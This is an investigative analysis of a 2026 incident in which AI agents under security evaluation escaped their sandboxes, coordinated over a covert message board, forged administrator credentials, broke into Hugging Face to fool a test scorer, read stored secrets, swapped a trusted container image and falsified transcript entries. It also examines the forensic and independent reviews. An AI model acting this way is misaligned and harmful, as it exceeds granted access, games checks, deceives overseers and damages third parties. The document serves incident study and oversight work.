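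OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well models find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments without normal internet access. Some escaped, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, to look for the test's solutions. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that helped investigate, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages over an unapproved channel, about 700 of which joined the attack. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem connected to the test, according to the Hugging Face summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

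### Three alerts at OpenAI

The agents got their software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. From May 12, they also used it to leave messages for each other. Most of the early warnings concern this server. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, and its times are in UTC.

| Alert | What responders found | What they did |
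|---|---|---|
| June 27: a monitoring tool reports a port sweep, an attempt to find out which machines on a network accept connections | An ExploitGym run was using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5: an alert follows an Artifactory outage that began late on July 4 | An unauthorized user, unauthorized repositories, plug-ins that could run commands, and changed settings | Took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
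| July 19, 12:03: the monitoring tool reports unusual identity-related calls from roles that belonged to Artifactory | Agents in an ExploitGym run had broken into OpenAI's own research systems | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

The responders on June 27 correctly identified where the activity came from, but they seem to have missed how far it had gone. The previous evening, agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory and created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37. Anyone who checked the server's list of administrators on June 27 could have found both. OpenAI's responders didn't find an unauthorized user until July 5, almost nine days after the agents created the accounts.

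The agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8. OpenAI's account mentions no further alert until July 19, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended. After that alert, the agents kept working for more than five hours before anyone began to stop the runs. In that time they read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

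OpenAI is the only source for most of this history. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it worked for OpenAI's lawyers. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written jointly with the evaluation group METR, focused on July 7 to 13, between the second and third alerts. METR (2026) adds that the outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims.

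### Why the warnings changed so little

OpenAI had recorded enough to be suspicious before the July 5 incident, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The on-call staff learned of the messages again on June 27. If the June case had been filed under the server's name, a search for "Artifactory" would have found it.

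The June alert was also easy to explain away, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack computers, so signs of an attack are normal during a run. This is a likely reason OpenAI's staff let the run continue, though the company has not said why they did. As in the ByteDance case, a pattern that innocent activity often produces is weak evidence of anything worse. The choice of machines to scan was better evidence, since the task covered scanning the assigned target but not the network around it.

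OpenAI later wrote that it had first seen the incident mainly as a security issue and only afterward as misalignment. The July 5 response reflected the security view. Responders closed the known route to administrator access, removed exposed credentials and reported the flaw to the server's maker. These repairs were sensible, but the agents kept looking for ways around their restrictions and regained internet access within a day of the restart.

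Rebuilding the server also cleared the message board. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the messages as deleted, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. But OpenAI probably still had a copy, because it had preserved the old server's storage and its later timeline dates the first message to the minute. Anyone who read the messages before July 7 would have seen agents sharing credentials and techniques, which would have been a strong reason to keep the evaluations off.

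OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior.

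### One credential for many agents

Many of the research workloads were designed to log in to Artifactory with the same credential. When one agent downloaded a package and another left a message, the server would have recorded the same user for both. OpenAI's controls were supposed to prevent "insufficient attribution", but the shared credential caused the same problem as a token shared by ten engineers. Sharing the credential also fell short of the CC6 guidance on identifying programs.

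An investigator has to combine the server's log with other records to find out which agent made a request. The job scheduler may show which run was using the network address the request came from. The agent's transcript, the stored record of its reasoning, commands and results, may contain the same request. OpenAI's report attributes many actions to one of the two models and some to a single agent. Much of this detail presumably came from the transcripts, which OpenAI reviewed.

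The time of a request is rarely enough to make the match. Redwood and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files, which would average about one every nine seconds over the seven days from July 7 to 13. At that rate, if the server's and transcripts' clocks differed by a minute, about seven messages would fall within the gap, so an investigator would also have to compare the text of the messages.

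OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6. This closed a route to administrator access but did not help with attribution, because the agents resumed their messages on July 8 with requests that needed no login. The log entries for those messages probably did not identify a user.

Other log entries would have shown the wrong user. The agents forged administrator tokens that Artifactory accepted, and on July 20 the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. As with Microsoft's stolen signing key, someone reading the log would have seen an apparently legitimate administrator. At Hugging Face, the agents used real users' credentials that had been exposed on the internet. One agent found 14 of them in a single public dataset. Hugging Face also had a shared credential with unrestricted access to a Kubernetes cluster, according to noze's *Hugging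 Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by giving each run its own token, which expires when the run ends, and logging which run received it. The token would still not prove which run used it, because these agents posted credentials for each other to use. The server should also log the container that each request came from, and software should raise an alert when a token arrives from a container that was never given it.

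### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

After the July 19 alert, OpenAI's security staff examined a file that the agents had stored with an outside company, which the report calls Organization 1. It led them to an account there that the agents had been using to store data and tools. The staff preserved the account's files and on July 20 found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face so it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization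 1 account.

| What appeared in both investigations | How it could be a coincidence |
|---|---|
| The credentials | Two unrelated attackers could have obtained the same ones |
| The Organization 1 account | Its credentials were in a public archive of leaked text, so anyone could have used it |
| OpenAI's Artifactory hostname | An outsider might know the name, but would have little reason to use it in an attack on Hugging Face |

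Someone who collects leaked credentials might have had both the Hugging Face credentials and those for the outside account, so those two matches are not fully independent. The hostname match is much harder to explain that way, and all three together left little doubt.

The companies made the connection partly by luck, because OpenAI had called Hugging Face only to get some credentials revoked. Hugging Face's disclosure contained no hostnames, accounts or file hashes that other companies could search for in their own logs. If Hugging Face had found the hostname by July 17 and mentioned it when OpenAI called, OpenAI could have started its investigation two days earlier, before the agents read the 956 secrets.

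### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to sort security signals. While stopping the attack, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside code sandbox, a machine for running test programs, which the agents had taken over and used as their base. The reconstruction relies mainly on these logs. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13.

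The investigators worked in roughly three stages:

1. They translated the sandbox's log entries into the commands that the agents had run and the test answers they had submitted.
2. They decoded the payloads, the pieces of code and data that the agents sent. The agents had split and encrypted many of them, but an AI model deciphered most.
3. They matched the actions with Hugging Face's own logs, in particular those from its programming interface, the machines that process datasets, and the containers on them.

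The third stage matters most for judging whether the logs can be trusted. The agents controlled the sandbox and could have edited its log. To fake a match between a command in that log and a request that Hugging Face received at the same moment, they would have had to falsify both records. This may have been possible, because they had also run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. The strongest matches are therefore with logs that Hugging Face kept somewhere the agents had not reached.

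A person who spent 30 seconds on each action would need 147 hours to read them all. Hugging Face used AI agents for the analysis and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Language models can misread a command, so an investigator who works this way should check important conclusions against the original log entries.

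Outsiders can compare the replay with OpenAI's timeline. The replay shows a peak on the third day, July 11, the day OpenAI says agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The start times match less closely. OpenAI first records the agents running code in the outside sandbox at 08:30 on July 9, six hours after the first action Hugging Face recorded. The earlier actions may have been ordinary test submissions, which Hugging Face also counted, but an investigator would want to see those entries.

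The 17,613 actions are only those Hugging Face could recover. In September, outside researchers found another large set of traces on a public link-shortening service, where the agents had stored code in the links themselves. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the researchers decoded more than 80,000 payloads. Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but it confirmed that the payloads matched its own findings and said they were duplicates. The two totals count different things, so the larger one does not mean that Hugging Face missed most of the attack. Still, a good deal of evidence was public for more than two months without either company collecting it. The researchers also found that agents had tried to delete traces of their own work.

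Hugging Face corrected its account several times. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it revised how long it said the campaign had lasted and how it described the datasets. On July 30 it clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's evaluation. It also said that an unknown third party had set up the outside sandbox and labeled it CyberGym.

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, which was the main concern for developers who download models from the site. It also said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The agents did edit a private code repository on July 13, where they opened a draft pull request (a proposal to add a change to the main code). OpenAI reports that the pull request was closed and its branch deleted without a merge or a release. This is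 relatively strong evidence that the change never reached the main code, because a code repository normally records every merge.

### The substituted container image

OpenAI had to settle a similar question with weaker records. Beginning on July 9, an agent tried to replace a trusted container image for CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym, and succeeded. The image was in Artifactory's cache, which stores recently requested files. After the replacement, any machine that requested the trusted image could have received the agent's version and run it automatically. The agent was trying to get its version to run on the machine it had been assigned to attack, so that it could complete its task.

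OpenAI confirmed that agents had published the false image and that the cache held it under the trusted name. It found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the image. The report does not list the records behind this conclusion, which would have to include several of the following.

| Record | What it can show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the false image, with its hash | What to search for | The agents may have published more than one version |
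| The times when the cache held it | Which period to search | A period that is too short leaves out some downloads |
| Artifactory's download log | Whether any machine fetched the image | If the log contains only names, the false image looks the same as the real one |
| Container starts on every machine, with image hashes | Whether any machine ran it | A machine that does not send its logs to the central store will be missing |
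| The images stored on each machine | Downloads that the other logs missed | The machine may have deleted the image, or someone may have reinstalled the machine |

The download log has the same weakness as the AWS entry with the "latest" label, because an image's name does not identify its contents. The agents could also reach the logs for part of the time, since they had administrator access to Artifactory on July 13 and control of a whole research cluster on July 19. Entries copied to a separate system before those dates would be the most reliable.

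Finding no download is more reassuring when the logs were more likely to show one. In a hypothetical case, investigators start with a 20% suspicion that some machine ran the image. If their logs would reveal 95% of such cases, an empty search lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If the logs would reveal only half, it falls to 11%. If the relevant logs have expired, it stays at 20%, although the company could truthfully say that it had found no evidence. Investigators can test their search by having a machine download a harmless marked image and checking whether the search finds it.

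The finding is plausible even without strong logs. OpenAI explains that a machine would have fetched the false image only if the evaluation system had created or restarted one of the target containers after the swap. A list of container starts in that period would show how many times a fetch could have happened, and if there were none, it would rule out a fetch.

### What OpenAI preserved

The responders saved the Organization 1 files before removing them from public view, and those files led OpenAI to Hugging Face the same day. The responders also disabled the 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. Disabling a repository does not necessarily destroy its contents. OpenAI later moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage and began to change their encryption keys, so investigators should still be able to test the model.

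Other steps put evidence at risk. The responders reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Reinstalling a machine normally erases its disk, including any images or local logs stored there. OpenAI's report does not mention copying the disks first.

At 17:11 on July 19, 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs, OpenAI's timeline records a "cleanup" and the deletion of containers and storage volumes that the agents had created. The entry does not show whether an agent or an employee did this. The difference matters because an agent would have been destroying evidence, while an employee might have been containing the attack.

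OpenAI's inventory of the model was also incomplete at first. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. On July 29, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family still in light use and shut it down.

### The changes OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised the same minimum monitoring across its research environments, covering identities and permissions, network traffic, and cluster management systems. It is adding sensors on individual machines and tripwires, decoys that no legitimate program has a reason to touch. Automated tests will regularly check whether the controls still work. OpenAI is also building a tool to stop evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, which could have shortened the five and a half hours on July 19.

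The largest change is that OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations where the model uses tools. For its more advanced Astra-class models, the rule also covers all other use with tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

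A rule like this would have changed the outcome on June 27, when the responders knew that the activity was real and let it continue, but the 30-minute rule might not have applied because that alert came from a network tool rather than a transcript monitor. In August, OpenAI was still developing broader triggers that would also cover security signals, such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. Both were present in June. The new plan will also specify which teams must take part and who can decide to stop or restart a run.

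OpenAI says it is improving how it collects and monitors security logs, but its published plan does not mention a separate credential for each agent, a retention period or tamper-evident storage. Without separate credentials, a future investigator alerted within minutes could still have to work out from transcripts which of a thousand agents had caused the alert.

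## The METR and Redwood review of whether the records could be trusted

Three outside researchers spent six days in July and August 2026 using such transcripts to work out what OpenAI's agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In their joint report of August 26, they are unusually open about the weaknesses in their evidence.

### What OpenAI allowed

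OpenAI and the reviewers planned a single visit, from July 29 to 31, but the reviewers returned for two days on August 5 and again on August 15 because the first sets of data left large gaps. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the agreement limited them to seven questions. These covered which models took part; the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning; any concealment or collaboration; and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behavior.

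The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own investigation.

The reviewers could publish the general terms of their access, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the reviewers paraphrased many other passages. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that the text didn't describe, and they wrote that it had not. Readers have to trust the reviewers' judgment of what was important, but these terms are better than those of an earlier review of OpenAI's safety tests, for which METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure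 agreement and needed the company's approval to publish.

The reviewers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

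### Two records of the same events

The evidence included a copy of the part of Artifactory's cache that the agents had used as their main message board. It held about 20 million files and directories, of which 1.2 million had names starting with "zz", the agents' usual prefix for messages. Nearly 90% of those 1.2 million were fragments, because an agent had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Redwood Research and METR put the pieces back together to reach their total of more than 70,000 messages and files. They and an OpenAI researcher also examined the entries without the prefix, which didn't look like deliberate messages.

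The other body of evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares their total length to 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 working years to read that much.

The reviewers had both the cache and the transcripts, so they could check one against the other. If a message appears in the cache, some transcript should contain the action that wrote it.

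### From 285 transcripts to 1,196

OpenAI assembled the first transcripts, about 285, by searching for signs of intrusion. Its search terms included Hugging Face's domain, the vulnerabilities the agents had exploited, and the outside sandbox they had used as a base. A search like this finds agents doing what investigators already know about, but it can miss an agent that organized the others without accessing Hugging Face.

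On their second visit, the reviewers estimated how much was missing. They drew 100 messages at random and found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, but could trace only three of those to an author in the set. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25%. Allowing for missed matches, it put the share of activity in the set at roughly 30%.

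For the third visit, OpenAI used a broader search that collected every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 containing the name of the main message board followed by "zz". It returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The search selected agents for using the board, whether or not they had done anything that looked like an intrusion.

With the larger set of records, the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit, Greenblatt wrote. The reviewers learned only then about an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments, and about how the agents had divided their work into large projects. The investigation also corrected a common belief about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains that the agents already knew how to produce the test's answers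 before the attack. Most of them wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The broader search could miss agents too, because it wouldn't match one that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board. Keeping the first set helped, since roughly 100 of its transcripts, judging from the totals, weren't among the 1,196.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

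The reviewers tested the combined set with another random sample of 100 messages from July 7 to 13, again leaving out files. An AI agent searched all the transcripts for the action that wrote each message, and tried other methods when a search failed. According to Redwood Research and METR, it found the exact action for 93 messages. It linked six more to an agent in the set, or to a script that such an agent had written, and found no author for one. The rows of the appendix's table add up to 101 instead of 100, which is a small error.

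The usual formula gives the margin of error for the 93:

1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 100) ≈ 0.05

The transcripts therefore contained the writing action for 93% of messages, plus or minus 5 percentage points. The formula for that margin is slightly inaccurate for shares this close to 100%, and a more exact method gives a range of 86% to 97%. The reviewers counted about 63,000 messages, excluding files, so the writing action was probably missing for about 4,400 of them, though the number could plausibly range from 2,000 to 9,000.

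The result for agents is better. If 99 of the 100 messages came from agents in the set, the true share is probably between about 95% and just under 100%. The reviewers wrote "well over 95%", which is a reasonable best guess but slightly stronger than this sample can establish.

Some of the missing actions had an innocent explanation. A few transcripts stopped hours before the agent's last message. In other cases the agent's container had reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. The reviewers estimated that 3–4% of the activity was missing because of resets alone. They had first calculated 7.5%, and OpenAI redacted the reasons for lowering the figure, so outsiders can't check that step.

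The tracing test starts from messages in the cache, so it can't reveal communication that took place elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this part of the cache held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory, but the reviewers didn't check the figure carefully. Agents also passed files to each other through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face.

The sample could easily miss a single crucial message, because each message had only a 1 in 630 chance of being drawn.

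### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover these within the available time and computing budget. The reviewers rebuilt them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance because it had run a command that displays the date or received a web page with a fresh time on it. They then spread the entries between two such moments evenly:

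t = t<sub>1</sub> + (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>) × (k − k<sub>1</sub>) / (k<sub>2</sub> − k<sub>1</sub>)

Here *k* is the entry's position in the transcript, and the numbered values belong to the clock readings before and after it. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so the method estimates its time as 14:10. But if one slow command at entry 205 took 25 of the 30 minutes, entry 220 happened at about 14:27.

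The reviewers measured such errors by hiding one known clock reading at a time and estimating it from its neighbors. In about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within 12 seconds of the truth, 90% were within about a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy because clock readings tend to cluster, so most of the entries tested had another reading nearby.

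The reviewers therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten of the times were clock readings, accurate to within seconds. The other ten were estimates between readings, accurate to within a few minutes. These results are encouraging, but each group of ten is a small sample.

Errors of a few minutes hardly matter for a day-by-day history of the attack, but they do when investigators want to know which agent copied which. Three agents seem to have used one of the techniques that spread through the group before the agent that announced it, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether this was true or an error in the times. OpenAI could evidently retrieve exact times for individual actions. Storing the time with each action from the start would have spared the reviewers from having to work out the times.

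### Who could have changed the cache

The cache has a gap in its chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and could have altered it before anyone examined it. The agents wrote the messages under review between July 8 and 13, but OpenAI didn't copy the cache until July 20. According to OpenAI, agents regained administrator access to Artifactory on July 13, so they may have been able to edit or delete old messages for up to a week before OpenAI made the copy.

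The reviewers searched the transcripts for attempts to change or remove messages and found some, but none that succeeded. They concluded that agents had probably not altered the cache in any important way, partly because the agents had little reason to. This seems right, since the agents relied on the board as a shared memory. But the reviewers had no transcripts from July 14 to 19, when deletion would have been easiest, so they couldn't check that period.

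Comparing the records in the other direction could reveal deletions. If a transcript contains an action that posted a message but the cache has no such message, someone may have deleted it. For a different purpose, the reviewers compiled a second list of messages from the transcripts, which had about 110,000 entries, more than the cache. They attributed most of the excess to failed attempts, such as messages that were too long to post. Deleted messages would also add to the excess, so an investigator would have to check whether each missing post had succeeded. If hashes of the messages had been stored outside OpenAI's cluster on July 13, investigators could have checked directly whether any message written by then had been deleted.

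OpenAI, the company under investigation, also supplied the transcripts. It attested that it had not redacted them, and the reviewers noticed no sign that it had. Still, OpenAI had both run the searches that selected the evidence and provided the exact times used to test it.

### When the suspect can write in the log

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or over 7% of the set. The falsifications that Redwood Research and METR saw were all small in scale. The agents wanted to fool the scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts, but a human investigator was reading the same entries.

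How much an entry proves therefore depends on whether the suspect could influence it.

| Record | What the agents could do to it |
|---|---|
| Log files inside an agent's own container | Edit or delete them, which some did; this had no effect on the transcripts, because a separate mechanism recorded those |
| Results of commands in the transcripts | Falsify some of them |
| Written reasoning in the transcripts | Nothing that the reviewers found; agents showed little interest in changing it |
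| Messages in the cache | Post freely, and perhaps edit or delete after July 13 |
| Logs at Hugging Face on servers the agents never reached | Nothing, except through the requests they sent |

Tamper-evident storage would not have helped with the command results, which were already false when they were logged. The developer has to keep a separate record of the action somewhere the agent can't reach, for instance by logging network traffic outside the agent's machine, and compare it with the command results.

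The transcripts are good evidence for the attacks they show but weaker evidence that an agent did nothing wrong at a particular moment. An agent that wants to pass a test has a reason to fake a harmless command but hardly any reason to fake an attack on Hugging Face.

The reviewers argued that larger deceptions were unlikely, because agents capable of hiding their tracks completely should also have left some half-successful attempts, and the search found none. This argument is plausible but depends on how well the search worked. The search missed at least one known falsifier, the agent that had started the message board, so the true share is probably somewhat above 7%.

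### AI agents as log analysts

The three reviewers had only six days, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. For each of twelve topics, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages, agents went through every transcript, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance. Other agents then read the best examples and wrote summaries. This produced well over a thousand pages, some of which the reviewers had no time to read.

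The analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't have made. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. The reviewers came across them in follow-up work on their last visit and then ran a search specifically for them. This weakness fits the novelist Robin Sloan's observation that a person who reads documents to answer a question also comes away with new questions, while a language model just returns an answer.

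The analysts could also be too lenient toward the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that reported this didn't make clear that the change was malicious. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this reasoning to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

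The reviewers didn't catch an analyst lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt adds that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage. For this incident, ordinary error seems the bigger problem. Still, an investigator can easily avoid relying on a suspect model alone by having another company's model repeat the important searches.

A person can check an analyst's claim to have found the action behind a message by opening the transcript. A claim that no agent ever deleted a message is much harder to check, because no single transcript can confirm it. Investigators could test how reliable such claims are by planting known examples in a copy of the transcripts. If an analyst found only 14 of 20 planted deletions, it would probably miss a good share of the real ones too.

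Greenblatt concluded that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at helping to investigate them. This incident was relatively easy in some respects because the agents wrote to each other and reasoned in ordinary language. If they had not revealed their reasoning, the reviewers would have had little except the commands and results, which were the part of the transcripts that agents had falsified.

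### Were the terms too narrow?

METR had published a proposal for such investigations the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considered necessary, and the reviewers got only part of that access.

| METR's proposal | What the reviewers got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
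| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | Nothing; the causes in training were out of scope |

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. She said outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. Platformer pointed to the days after July 13, when the agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI. That was arguably the most serious part of the incident, and the public has only OpenAI's short account of it.

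In September, Fortune (2026) reported on another message board, which OpenAI's agents had set up on a German wiki. Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

Other critics objected to calling the review independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. The reviewers partly conceded this in a footnote. They wrote that they had been aware that they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stood by their conclusions.

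The reviewers mainly replied that OpenAI had been forthcoming. It answered their questions, gave them unredacted reasoning and twice invited them back to look at more data. They called the exercise an excellent precedent. METR had also acknowledged in its proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. This is a fair defense of a short first review, but it doesn't explain why nobody outside OpenAI has examined the later period since.

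In their first two drafts, the reviewers wrote that the data were too incomplete for confident conclusions. OpenAI could have published the report with that warning, but both times it invited them back. On the third visit, it gave them the transcripts that changed their account of the attack.
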